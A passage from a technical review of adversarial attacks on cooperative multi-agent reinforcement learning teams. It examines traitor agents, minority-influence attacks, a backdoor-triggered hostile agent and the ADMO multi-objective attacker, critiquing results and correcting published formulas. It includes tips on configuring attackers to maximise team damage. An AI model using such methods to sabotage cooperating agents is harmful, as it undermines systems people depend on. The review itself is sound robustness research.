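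The strategically timed attack caused the largest losses. In cooperative navigation, where three agents try to cover three landmarks, it cut the team's reward by 33 per cent. In physical deception, where two agents try to keep an opponent from learning which of two landmarks is the target, it cut the reward by about 86 per cent. In a battle of three marines against three in StarCraft II, a strategy video game that researchers often use to test cooperative teams, the loss was 84 per cent in the white-box version and 89.6 per cent in the black-box version.

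The win rates in StarCraft II give a clearer idea of what these attacks can do. Without an attack, the team won 95.5 per cent of its battles. With one, it won the following percentages (white-box first, black-box second):

| Share of steps attacked | Randomly timed | Strategically timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.0 / 47.5 | 18.0 / 13.5 | 19.0 / 13.5 | 21.0 / 52.8 |
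| 50% | 6.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 6.0 / 8.0 | 5.0 / 14.4 |
| 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If the attacker controls its marine all the time, random actions are as damaging as any trained strategy. Random actions at every step were also about as damaging in cooperative navigation, where they left the team covering 0.50 landmarks on average, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for the other white-box attacks and 1.61 without an attack. Losing one useful member takes away a third of a three-member team's strength, which alone may explain much of the damage. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues could have settled this by testing an idle agent, but they did not.

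Strategy matters more when the attacker intervenes rarely. An attacker that intervened at 25 per cent of steps and chose them well left the team winning less than a fifth of its battles, although the black-box zero-sum attack was slightly less effective than random actions. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues attribute the strategically timed attack's strength to its choice of moments. But timing can't explain why it also did more damage than the randomly timed attack in the physical deception task when both intervened at every step.

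Recordings of the games suggest that the attacker sometimes misleads its teammates as well as withholding help. Under the counterfactual attack, the hostile marine sometimes lured a teammate into starting the fight and then ran away. In cooperative navigation, the attacker left its landmark just before a teammate reached another one. The teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode.

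### Adversarial Minority Influence

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed specifically to mislead teammates. It is named after the idea in social psychology that a small minority can sway a majority. The attack again works only through one agent's harmful behaviour, and the victims' policies are frozen. The attacker doesn't know the victims' neural networks or rewards. While training in a simulator, it sees the full state of the game and receives a reward, $r^\alpha$, for the harm it does. Once deployed, it has only its own observations.

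#### Measuring influence in one direction

The attacker first trains a neural network, $p_\phi$, to predict each victim's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. It could then measure its influence on victim $i$ by mutual information, which is how much knowing the attacker's action reduces the uncertainty about what the victim does next:

$$I\big(a^\alpha_t;\,a^i_{t+1}\big)=\underbrace{H\big(a^i_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf a^\nu_t\big)}_{\text{uncertainty without } a^\alpha_t}-\underbrace{H\big(a^i_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^\alpha_t,\mathbf a^\nu_t\big)}_{\text{uncertainty with } a^\alpha_t}.$$

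Here $a^\alpha_t$ is the attacker's action, $\mathbf a^\nu_t$ are the victims' current actions, and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

Mutual information is a flawed measure of influence because it also rises when the attacker only predicts the victim. The attacker can increase the first term by making the victim's behaviour more varied, or shrink the second by making its own action a better clue to what the victim is about to do. A robot that turns left whenever its neighbour is about to turn left predicts the neighbour very well without influencing it. Because only the attacker learns, it can follow the victims much more easily than it can change their behaviour.

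Li, Guo and colleagues therefore drop the second term. The first term averages the prediction over all the actions the attacker might have taken, so the attacker can't raise its score by matching a particular action to the victim's. But this term doesn't measure influence alone, because a victim that acts erratically regardless of what the attacker does also has high entropy.

Making victims erratic is also not the most harmful thing an attacker can do. The final version of the attack instead gives each victim a target action and rewards the attacker for making that action likely. In games with a fixed list of actions, such as StarCraft II, the score for victim $i$ is the negative distance between the averaged prediction and the target. It simplifies to

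$$I_i=-2\,(1-q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the average predicted probability that the victim takes the target action. If the attacker raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the score improves from −1.6 to −0.6.

#### Choosing what each victim should do

A second learner chooses the targets. This "targeted adversarial oracle" sees the full state and proposes an action for each victim at every step. It never acts in the game. It is rewarded with $r^\alpha$, like the attacker, and can affect the game only through the attacker, whose full reward is

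$$r^\alpha+\lambda\sum_i I_i .$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much pushing victims towards their targets counts in the attacker's objective. The attacker and the oracle train together by trial and error, so the oracle has to find actions that would hurt the team in the long run and that the attacker can bring about. In one StarCraft II battle, the oracle gave fairly definite targets to victims that were easy to influence and vaguer ones to a victim that was not. The attacker needs the oracle only during training.

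#### What the attack achieved

Li, Guo and colleagues compared the attack with four earlier ones on twelve simulated tasks, with five runs each. Six were StarCraft II battles, and six came from multi-agent MuJoCo, a physics simulation in which several agents each control some of a robot's joints and the attacker tries to slow the robot down. The new attack performed best in 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers plot the attacker's reward rather than the win rate or the robot's speed, so it is hard to tell how much more damage the new attack did.

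A further experiment supports measuring influence in one direction. In a MuJoCo task with six agents, each moving one joint of a running robot, they put the discarded term back, and the attack did worse than a plain attacker trained only on $r^\alpha$. The weight also needs tuning. The best value was 0.1 in one StarCraft II battle and 1 in the running task, and larger values were not always better.

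In a battle of 10 marines against 11, the victims split up, reached the enemy at different times and stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. *BLAST* (2025) found similar behaviour using a backdoor attack. When triggered, the hostile agent left the main battle but stayed within sight of its teammates, and some of them moved into bad positions. The rest attacked less, moved more and no longer concentrated their fire, and the whole team died. The two attacks create the hostile agent in different ways, which makes it more likely that the weakness lies in the teams and not in one attack method.

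Li, Guo and colleagues also tested their attack on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. The robots learned their policies in simulation, then ran them unchanged in a real arena, ten times for each attack. The attacker's reward, which was based on the distances between robots, was on average 5.43 higher than under the best rival attack, a statistically significant difference. In the example they photographed, one victim joined the attacker while the others gathered as usual. None of the rival attacks lured any robot away. This is good evidence that an attack learned in simulation can work on real robots, but the damage was modest.

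### Adding traitors to a complete team

In the experiments so far, the attacker takes the place of an honest agent, so the team both loses a member and gains an enemy. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *CuDA2* by adding traitors to a complete team. They trained teams of six or eight marines to beat an equal number of enemies, froze the teams' policies, and then added one, two or three traitors. The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and get in their way.

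A traitor's basic reward is the negative of the team's reward. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that traitors learn slowly from this alone, because it is hard to connect a small nudge with a defeat much later. So they also gave traitors a bonus for pushing the victims into unfamiliar positions, where their frozen policies are more likely to fail.

The method uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar the victims' positions are. Both take those positions as input. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error, $N(s)$, is small for positions that were common in the second network's training and large for new ones. Before the attack, the second network trains on games in which the traitors move at random, so that positions caused by aimless bumping no longer count as new.

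The traitor does not simply receive $N(s)$ as a bonus, since it might then seek out novelty instead of harming the team. It receives the discounted change, $\gamma N(s_{t+1})-N(s_t)$. With $N$ set to zero at the end of the episode, these bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(\gamma N(s_{t+1})-N(s_t)\big)=-N(s_0),$$

because all the terms in between cancel out. The total depends only on the starting state, which the traitor cannot change. The bonus can therefore guide learning without altering which policy is best.

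Chen, Liao and colleagues compared their method with traitors that stand still, traitors that move at random, and traitors trained only on the negative of the team's reward. The six marines won nearly all their battles before a traitor joined. With one traitor, the new method lowered their win rate more than the other three, whichever of three common training methods the team had used. It outperformed the plain negative reward most clearly with two or three traitors. Traitors trained only on the negative reward tended to run away, while those trained with the new method's bonus bumped into their teammates at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of the teammates' field of view.

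The comparison with a motionless traitor shows that the traitors' behaviour matters, not just the presence of an extra body. However, each experiment had only five runs, and the win rates appear only as curves. The test of the bonus's special form against plain novelty-seeking uses maps of where the agents moved, not win rates. The victims also cannot adapt, and Chen, Liao and colleagues leave detecting traitors and defending against them to future work.

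*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an attacker that acts through a neutral agent. In StarCraft II, the victims' win rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent on a map with eight marines, and from 96 per cent to zero on a map with a mixed team. The neutral agent does not replace anyone, so losing a team member can't explain these results. The effect was smaller in one of the two driving scenarios, a road intersection, where the success rate fell from 72 to 28 per cent. This contradicts the paper's summary, which puts the win rate under attack at 10 per cent or less everywhere.

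### Attacks that switch between agents

Researchers have recently questioned whether an attacker should stick to one agent. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker strikes one agent first and then turns to others that could help the team recover. In one example battle, the attacker struck first at step 5 and again at steps 6 to 8, and the enemy wiped out the team. A team trained to withstand the attack won its example battle. These single examples don't measure how often the attack or the defense succeeds.

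Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, object to Li, Guo and colleagues' assumption that the attacker controls an agent's actions, which they say is rare in practice. They also argue that the most damaging agent to attack changes during an episode. Their attacker picks a victim at every step and alters its observations so that the victim chooses a harmful action. This attack did more damage than four others in nearly all settings across eight environments.

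Their objection applies partly to their own method, because their attacker can still control agents' actions during training. The argument for switching agents is stronger. An attacker that can choose a new agent at every step can also keep the same one, so with equal control over actions it can do at least as much harm as one limited to a single agent. The results for a single fixed agent may therefore understate the harm an attacker with wider access could do.

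## How does an attacker pursue several objectives at once?

An attacker may want to earn a high reward and also make its team fail. In ER(2,1) these aims conflict, because the attacker can collect its reward of 10 at the door only if the team succeeds. PIMbot's simpler attacks avoid this conflict because each follows one fixed procedure. In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues added ADMO (adaptive multi-objective optimization), which gives the attacker two objectives and sets the weight of each at every learning step.

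### Three ways to combine objectives

The simplest way is a fixed weighted sum. Suppose the attacker gives its own return a weight of $w$ and low team welfare a weight of $1-w$, and compares two outcomes in ER(2,1). If it leaves while its partner pulls the lever, it earns 10 and team welfare is 9. If nobody moves, both numbers are 0. It prefers the door when

$$10\,w-9\,(1-w)>0,$$

which means $w>9/19$, or about 0.47. At 0.46 the attacker stays put, and at 0.48 it heads for the door. No weight makes it strictly prefer a compromise, such as letting the team succeed in a fifth of episodes, because the score of any mixture lies between the scores of the two pure outcomes.

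Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider a weighted sum sensible only when the objectives don't compete, and object that finding good weights takes either a computationally heavy search or a rule of thumb. They instead look for Pareto-optimal solutions, those for which no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) explains that varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal solution if the losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. Even then, evenly spaced weights may give unevenly spaced solutions. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so a weighted sum may miss some trade-offs whatever the weights.

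A second way is to pursue one objective while keeping the others within set limits. The attacker could maximise its own return while letting the team succeed in at most a fifth of episodes. In ER(2,1) it would then take the door about one time in five and get a return of about 2 per episode, the compromise that the weighted sum could not single out. Limits on the amount of tampering by an outside attacker work in the same way. However, the attacker has to choose the limit in advance and be able to tell when it has reached it.

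The third way is to recompute the weights at every step. The attacker calculates the gradient of each objective and looks for a step that improves both. The attacker doesn't have to set weights or limits beforehand, but gives up control over which compromise it reaches. ADMO mainly uses this method, but it also uses fixed weights on two minor terms and a hard budget for payments.

### ADMO's two losses

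ADMO trains the attacker's policy parameters $\theta^a$ and the parameters of its incentive function $\eta^a$ together, as one list $\omega$. It expresses the attacker's goals as two smooth losses, which the attacker tries to minimise, instead of choosing among the idle, reversed and overpaying attackers. Li and colleagues argue that those strategies are discrete and hard to optimise directly.

The first is the incentive loss:

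$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inc}}=-\Big(J^a-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq a}J^j\Big)+\beta_b\,L(\eta^a).$$

The bracketed term is the attacker's lead, meaning its return minus the average return of the other $N-1$ agents. $L$ is the cost of the payments it makes, as in LIO, and $\beta_b$ is a fixed weight. An attacker that leaves ER(2,1) without paying anyone has a lead of 11. An attacker can increase its lead by earning more or by making the others earn less, and the two can require different behaviour outside purely competitive games.

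Returns include payments received, so a payment counts against the attacker twice, by raising the recipient's return and by adding to the cost. PIMbot's own fake incentive does very badly by this measure, because a victim that stalls to collect it finishes with a return about 245 higher than the attacker's, even though the team has failed. Payments can lower this loss only through what the recipients learn from them, so ADMO needs the same kind of gradient as LIO. The published algorithm has only one line for this stage, an instruction to get the two gradients.

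The second is the policy loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pol}}=-s\,W+\lambda_d\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2 .$$

$W$ is team welfare, and $s$ is either +1 or −1. Reducing the loss raises welfare when $s=+1$ and lowers it when $s=-1$. In the second case, the attacker targets the whole team's reward, which the reverse policy did not do. The last term, with fixed weight $\lambda_d$, penalises the attacker for moving far from a reference policy, which is a saved copy of its own recent policy. Li and colleagues use this squared distance between parameters as a substitute for the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ, because it takes less computation. The substitute is rough, since the same change in parameters can alter behaviour a great deal or hardly at all.

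ADMO then minimises

$$w_1\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inc}}+w_2\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pol}},\qquad w_1+w_2=1,\quad w_1\ge c_1,\quad w_2\ge c_2 .$$

The floors $c_1$ and $c_2$ start at 0.1, so that neither objective drops out.

With two agents, the weights have a simple meaning. Let $J^b$ be the partner's return, and leave out the payment cost and the drift penalty. The attacker then maximises the following:

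| Weight on the incentive loss | $s=+1$ | $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $J^a+0.8\,J^b$ | $-0.8\,J^a-J^b$ |
| 0.5 | $J^a$ | $-J^b$ |
| 0.9 | $J^a-0.8\,J^b$ | $0.8\,J^a-J^b$ |

With equal weights, the attacker is purely selfish in one mode and purely harmful in the other. With a weight of 0.1 and $s=-1$, it will sacrifice its own reward to hurt its partner. With a weight of 0.9, the two modes are almost the same. Changing the weights at every step therefore changes the attacker's goal as well as how it pursues that goal.

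### Finding a step that lowers both losses

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two losses. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, so the attacker moves its parameters by $-\varepsilon d$, where $d$ combines the two gradients and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. To first order, loss $i$ then changes by $-\varepsilon\,g_i\cdot d$, so both losses fall if $d$ has a positive inner product with both gradients.

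In *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, Désidéri (2012) showed how to construct a direction that improves all objectives at once. His method takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. For example, if two gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, their weighted averages end on the line segment between the arrowheads, and the shortest average ends at the point on that segment closest to where the arrows start.

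For two gradients, this means choosing $w_1$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\,w_1g_1+(1-w_1)\,g_2\,\big\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\big(w_1g_1+(1-w_1)g_2\big)\cdot(g_1-g_2)=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
w_1=\frac{g_2\cdot(g_2-g_1)}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}.$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the minimum is at 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Sener and Koltun use this formula with the same cut-offs.

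The equation on the left also shows why the shortest vector works. It makes the combined vector $d$ perpendicular to $g_1-g_2$, so $d\cdot g_1=d\cdot g_2$. Because $d$ is a weighted average of the two gradients, both products equal $\|d\|^2$, and both losses fall at the same rate unless $d$ is zero. If a cut-off applies, $d$ is the shorter gradient, and the other loss falls at least as fast.

Take $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. A step along the first gradient alone would raise the second loss, and vice versa. The formula gives

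$$w_1=\frac{(-1,1)\cdot(-3,1)}{3^2+1^2}=\frac{4}{10}=0.4,\qquad w_2=0.6,$$

$$d=0.4\,(2,0)+0.6\,(-1,1)=(0.2,\,0.6).$$

The inner product of $d$ with each gradient is 0.4, so both losses fall by $0.4\,\varepsilon$. Equal weights would give $d=(0.5,0.5)$, whose inner products with the gradients are 1 and 0. The first loss would fall faster, but to first order, the second would not change.

The weights depend on the lengths of the gradients, not on how important each goal is to the attacker, and the longer gradient tends to get the smaller weight. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this dependence on scale among the method's limitations. For example, multiplying the first loss by ten changes its gradient to $(20,0)$ and reduces its weight from 0.4 to about 0.05. Measuring the attacker's lead in different units would therefore change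 how it trades off its goals.

A weight of 0.05 is also below ADMO's initial floor. Raising it to 0.1 gives $d=(1.1,0.9)$, whose inner product with the second gradient is −0.2, so the second loss now rises. The floor ensures that each objective has some influence on the step, but the step may no longer improve both objectives.

### The full update loop

Each iteration of ADMO runs as follows.

1. The attacker plays some episodes and estimates its own return, the others' average return, team welfare and the success rate.
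2. It updates running averages of the success rate and of a variance, which it uses to set the floors.
3. It computes the two losses and their gradients.
4. It adjusts the floors. Li and colleagues associate a high $c_1$ with erratic incentives and a high $c_2$ with stalled progress.
5. It solves for the weights and combines the gradients.
6. If the combined gradient is not zero, it updates its policy and incentive function using AdamW, a common optimiser, with a limit on the size of the step. If the gradient is zero, it changes nothing.
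7. At regular intervals it saves its current policy as the new reference. If the squared-distance term exceeds 0.5, it temporarily sets the drift penalty's weight to 0.05.
8. If its payments have exceeded their budget, it stops paying until the next episode.

As printed, the drift check in step 7 can never take effect. The algorithm replaces the reference policy before measuring the distance to it, so the measured distance is always zero. Reversing the two lines would fix this.

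Li and colleagues describe PIMbot as switching in real time between enriching itself and disrupting the team. In the published loop, however, the attacker sets $s$ once at the start and never changes it. Only the weights and floors adapt. These changes can shift the attacker's aims considerably, as the table above shows, but an attacker with $s=+1$ never makes minimising team welfare a goal in itself.

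### When the two gradients cancel

Suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. The formula gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the combined gradient is zero. To first order, any small step either lowers one loss and raises the other or changes neither. Such a point is Pareto-stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, equals zero. ADMO skips its update at such points.

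In the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, this can mean very little. Suppose the attacker's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating, and that payments and the partner's policy stay fixed. Cooperating costs the attacker 1 and gives its partner 2, so it reduces the attacker's lead by 3 and raises team welfare by 1. With $s=+1$, the attacker wants both a larger lead and higher welfare. The gradients are then 3 and −1, leaving out a common factor and the drift penalty, and weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel them exactly. This holds at every probability of cooperating, so the attacker stays at its starting probability, whether that is 50 or 90 per cent.

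All of these policies are Pareto optimal for the attacker's two objectives, because none beats another on both. But the attacker should defect if it cares mainly about its lead and cooperate if it cares mainly about welfare. The method doesn't favor any of these policies, so the attacker stays with the one it started with. Li and colleagues' version of the game has memory, which gives the policy more parameters and makes exact cancellation less likely. Near-cancellation is still one possible reason that ADMO had little effect on LIO agents in that game.

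A Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow* (2025) sets out the usual conditions. If the losses are convex, no other solution improves on a Pareto-stationary point in every loss at once, and if they are strictly convex, the point is Pareto optimal. Without convexity, the point may be poor, with much better solutions some distance away. Policies that almost always take the same action are a particular danger, because both gradients are close to zero whether the action is good or bad. An attacker stuck standing at the start of Escape Room could count as nearly Pareto-stationary for this reason alone.

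Li and colleagues write that their Pareto-stationary updates ensure stable trade-offs between the attacker's reward and the disruption of the team. The trade-offs may be stable, but an attacker whose policy has stopped changing has not necessarily found the attack that does the most harm, the one that earns the most reward, or even a good compromise.

### Three problems in the published formulas

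Li and colleagues calculate the weights with a general matrix formula instead of the two-gradient formula above. The two formulas should give the same weights, but only after the matrix formula is corrected from its printed version.

**The matrix has the wrong shape.** Li and colleagues define $\mathcal G$ as a matrix with the two gradients as its columns, one row for each parameter, and then use $\mathcal G\mathcal G^\top$. This product has a row and a column for every parameter. In their embedded tests, the policy network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, with 32,768 connections between them, so the matrix would have more than a billion entries. It also couldn't multiply a list of two weights. The formula needs the 2-by-2 table of inner products, $A=\mathcal G^\top\mathcal G$, which in the worked example is

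$$A=\begin{pmatrix}g_1\cdot g_1&g_1\cdot g_2\\ g_2\cdot g_1&g_2\cdot g_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

They clearly mean this, and the error is only in the notation, because they describe the entries as inner products and the resulting system as 3-by-3 (two weights and one auxiliary unknown).

**The formula does not enforce the floors.** With $A$ corrected, the formula solves

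$$A\hat w+\lambda e=-Ac,\qquad e^\top\hat w=1-e^\top c,$$

where $c$ holds the two floors, $e=(1,1)^\top$, and $\lambda$ is the auxiliary unknown that makes the weights add up correctly. Substituting $w=\hat w+c$ turns this into

$$Aw+\lambda e=0,\qquad e^\top w=1,$$

from which the floors have disappeared. So $\hat w$ is not the weight itself but the amount by which the weight exceeds its floor, and nothing stops that amount from being negative. To get valid weights, one has to correct any negative amounts and then add the floors back. Li and colleagues' equations show neither step, and their update multiplies the gradients by $\hat w$ directly.

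In the worked example, with both floors at 0.1, $\hat w$ is $(0.3,0.5)$ and the step direction is $(0.1,0.5)$. Both losses still fall, though no longer equally. If the attacker raises the second floor to 0.5 to emphasize the policy loss, that loss's weight in the update instead drops to 0.1. The direction becomes $(0.5,0.1)$, and the policy loss rises.

The result can be worse when the objectives agree. In the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with $s=-1$, defecting both increases the attacker's lead and lowers team welfare, with gradients of 3 and 1. The formula without cut-offs gives weights of −0.5 and 1.5, so the weighted gradients cancel and the attacker's policy doesn't change, even though it should defect. With floors of 0.1 that are not added back, the weights are −0.6 and 1.4 and the combined gradient is −0.4. The attacker would then learn to cooperate more, which makes both of its losses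 worse.

These faults are in the printed equations, and a working program may well include the missing steps. With two objectives, calculating $w_1$ as before and then clipping it to the range $[c_1, 1-c_2]$ fixes the problem.

**The explanation of $s$ appears to have the sign reversed.** In the policy loss, $s=+1$ rewards higher team welfare and $s=-1$ rewards lower welfare. But Li and colleagues write that with $s=+1$ and a high floor the controller "prefers adversarial pressure", and they associate $s=-1$ with shaping at the policy level. The wording is vague enough to allow other readings, but anyone who wants the attacker to damage the team should follow the loss and use $s=-1$.

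### Where the method comes from and what it guarantees

The matrix formula closely matches one in *PE LTR*, demonstration code for a ranking method that Alibaba presented in 2019 to balance clicks against sales in online shopping. The code stores gradients as rows, so its $GG^\top$ is the small table of inner products, which probably explains the mix-up over the matrix's shape. After solving the equations, the code finds the closest non-negative amounts with the right total and adds the floors. An earlier demonstration by jackielinxiao (2019), in *PE-LTR*, has no floors but also corrects negative weights. This correction gives the exact constrained minimum for two objectives but generally only an approximation for three or more, because the closest valid weights need not give the shortest combined gradient.

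*Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the shopping method as based on Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm. Désidéri proved that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point when the objectives are smooth functions. In an earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), he presented it as a preliminary, cooperative phase in which every objective improves. After this phase reaches the Pareto set, the user can either stop or begin a competitive phase, in which the objectives become players in a game and control different variables. ADMO includes only the cooperative phase, so it has no later phase for deciding which objective should gain at the other's expense, a decision an attacker faces once its two aims conflict.

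Chance largely determines where the cooperative phase ends. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises the method because it can converge to any point on the Pareto set, with no explicit control over which one. In ADMO, the end point may depend on the attacker's initial policy, the scale of its rewards and what the other agents did early in training.

The convergence proof also assumes conditions that ADMO doesn't meet. The attacker has to estimate its gradients from a limited number of episodes. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* extends the method to objectives that are averages over random outcomes and proves convergence for that case, so noise alone doesn't rule out convergence. But the other agents in PIMbot keep learning, which changes the attacker's losses even while its own parameters stay the same, so a Pareto-stationary point may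 not remain stationary. Li and colleagues leave a convergence analysis under partial observability to future work.

The choice of optimiser weakens the guarantee further. Instead of moving along the combined gradient, AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Apart from a small weight-decay term, its first update uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry. In the worked example, it would replace the balanced direction $(0.2,0.6)$ with $(1,1)$, the same direction that equal weights give, so the second loss would again fail to improve. Later updates differ because they average over past gradients, but they do not restore the guarantee. Running the attack with fixed, equal weights and the same optimiser would show how much the balancing contributes.

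## What did the attack with several objectives do to success rates and rewards?

Li and colleagues tested ADMO on teams trained with LIO, whose agents can reward one another, and on teams trained with Reciprocators, a 2024 method whose agents return favours and retaliate for harm through their ordinary actions. They always compared a team containing an ADMO attacker with an honest team trained by the same method, with ten runs for each environment. The paper presents the results as curves and describes them mainly in words, with rough percentages for some games and no significance tests.

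In Escape Room with LIO, the attacker earned more than its teammates, and the team seems to have kept completing the task. In Stag Hunt with LIO, and in all three games with Reciprocators, the team's success collapsed. ADMO can be set to either raise or lower the team's welfare, and Li and colleagues don't state which setting they used in each experiment, so part of the difference may come from the attacker's goal rather than the game or the victims.

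### Escape Room with LIO

Li and colleagues plot a separate success rate for each agent but don't define it. Success probably means leaving through the door, since that is the only way to earn 10. They report that the attacker's rate was much higher on average in ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3), with a wider spread at the top. The attacker's reward also rose clearly above its teammates' rewards, which fell or varied more.

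Ten runs is a small sample for this kind of result. In an honest ER(2,1) pair, one agent usually ends up leaving for a reward of 10 while the other pulls the lever for −1. If both agents are equally likely to be the one that leaves, a given agent will leave in at least eight of ten runs about 5 per cent of the time. It would then average 7.8 or more, instead of the expected 4.5, without any attack. But chance alone is unlikely to favour the same agent in all three versions of the game, so the attacker's advantage is probably real.

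Episode length gives a clue to whether the team still finished. An episode of Escape Room can end after one step if the agents take the right positions at once. If PIMbot keeps the five-step limit of the original game, and a fraction $p$ of episodes succeed at the first step while the rest fail, the average length is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 5=5-4p .$$

A success rate of 90 per cent gives an average episode of 1.4 steps, and a rate of 10 per cent gives 4.6. Li and colleagues report only modest changes, with slightly longer and more variable episodes in some versions. A collapse in the team's success would have lengthened the episodes much more, unless the honest teams were already slow.

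The paper attributes the longer episodes partly to the extra computations that ADMO performs. This is unlikely if a step is one move in the game, because extra computation takes time but doesn't add moves. The teammates may instead have needed longer to settle into their roles.

Li and colleagues also treat long episodes as a sign that the attack is failing. This makes sense if the attacker wants to leave through the door, but an attacker that wants the team to fail would prefer long episodes. They seem to have judged these experiments only by the attacker's gain.

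Partial communication, in which the attacker ignores the incentives it receives, had already produced this pattern. The Escape Room results with LIO therefore don't show that a second objective has any additional effect.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with LIO

ADMO had little effect on LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Li and colleagues describe the success rates as essentially flat and all agents' rewards as near zero.

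The "near zero" rewards are puzzling because the two agents' extrinsic rewards add up to between −2 and −4 per round whatever they do, so both cannot be close to zero. Either the curves include payments, or the rewards are on another scale, or "near zero" loosely describes values such as −1. If payments count, two agents that cooperate and pay each other 1 per round would each record $-1+1=0$, so the curves could show a pair that cooperated throughout the attack.

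A flat success rate is just as hard to interpret without a definition of success. The rate may have stayed high because the agents resisted the attack, or it may have been near zero even for the honest pair, which would have left the attack no success to reduce. The honest pair's extrinsic rewards would distinguish these cases, since each agent would receive about −1 per round for steady cooperation and about −2 for steady defection.

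### Stag Hunt with LIO

The attack damaged LIO teams most clearly in Stag Hunt. Li and colleagues trained groups of two, three and four agents for 5,000 episodes. Groups without an attacker gradually learned to hunt the stag together, while the success rate of groups with one fell towards zero.

A success rate near zero is surprising, because a group that hunts only hares should still score 0.2 if hares count in the team's reward. There are several ways to get a lower score:

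| What the group does | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hunts hares, and hares count | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The attacker hunts hares, the others keep hunting the stag, and hares count | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| No stag is caught, and hares do not count | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row assumes that a failed stag hunt gives no reward. The victims get a safe reward of 1 each in the first case, where they have given up on the stag, but nothing in the second, where they have not adapted. If the measure ignores hares, it cannot distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues also mention the stag's location, so their agents may have to move to their prey, and an agent could then also score zero by catching neither animal. Separate rewards for the attacker and the victims would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only success rates for Stag Hunt.

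If untrained agents choose between stag and hare at random, all of them choose the stag in 25 per cent of hunts with two agents but only about 6 per cent with four. A four-agent group therefore starts with little success to lose, and the damage is better measured against the trained honest group. That comparison may change with longer training, because LIO needed 14,000 to 20,000 episodes to converge in Escape Room and its Stag Hunt groups may still have been improving after 5,000.

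An attacker can stop the group from catching stags without ADMO by hunting a hare every time, because the stag then escapes whatever the others do. Li and colleagues describe the ADMO attacker as doing much the same. Comparing ADMO with an attacker that always hunts hares would have shown whether ADMO causes any harm beyond withholding one hunter.

### How Reciprocators work

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces Reciprocators, which are designed to encourage cooperation without transferring rewards between agents. A Reciprocator's own learning algorithm gives it an extra reward for treating another agent as that agent has treated it.

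The method begins with a measure of influence. Let $Q_j(s,\mathbf a)$ be the return that agent $j$ can expect after all agents take the actions $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$'s influence on $j$ is the difference between this and what $j$ could have expected if $i$ had acted as it usually does:

$$V_{i\to j}=Q_j(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_b \pi^i(b)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf a^{-i},b).$$

Here $\mathbf a^{-i}$ are the other agents' actions, and the sum averages over the actions $b$ that $i$ might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. A positive value means that $i$ was more helpful than usual.

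The Reciprocator, $r$, keeps a running balance for each other agent. The balance rises when the other agent helps it and falls when it helps the other agent:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+V_{i\to r}-V_{r\to i}.$$

The Reciprocator's extra reward at each step is the previous balance multiplied by its current influence on the other agent, $B_{t-1}V_{r\to i}$. This product is positive if the Reciprocator helps an agent to which it owes a favour, or harms one that has harmed it. Subtracting its own influence from the balance stops the Reciprocator from responding endlessly to one favour or injury.

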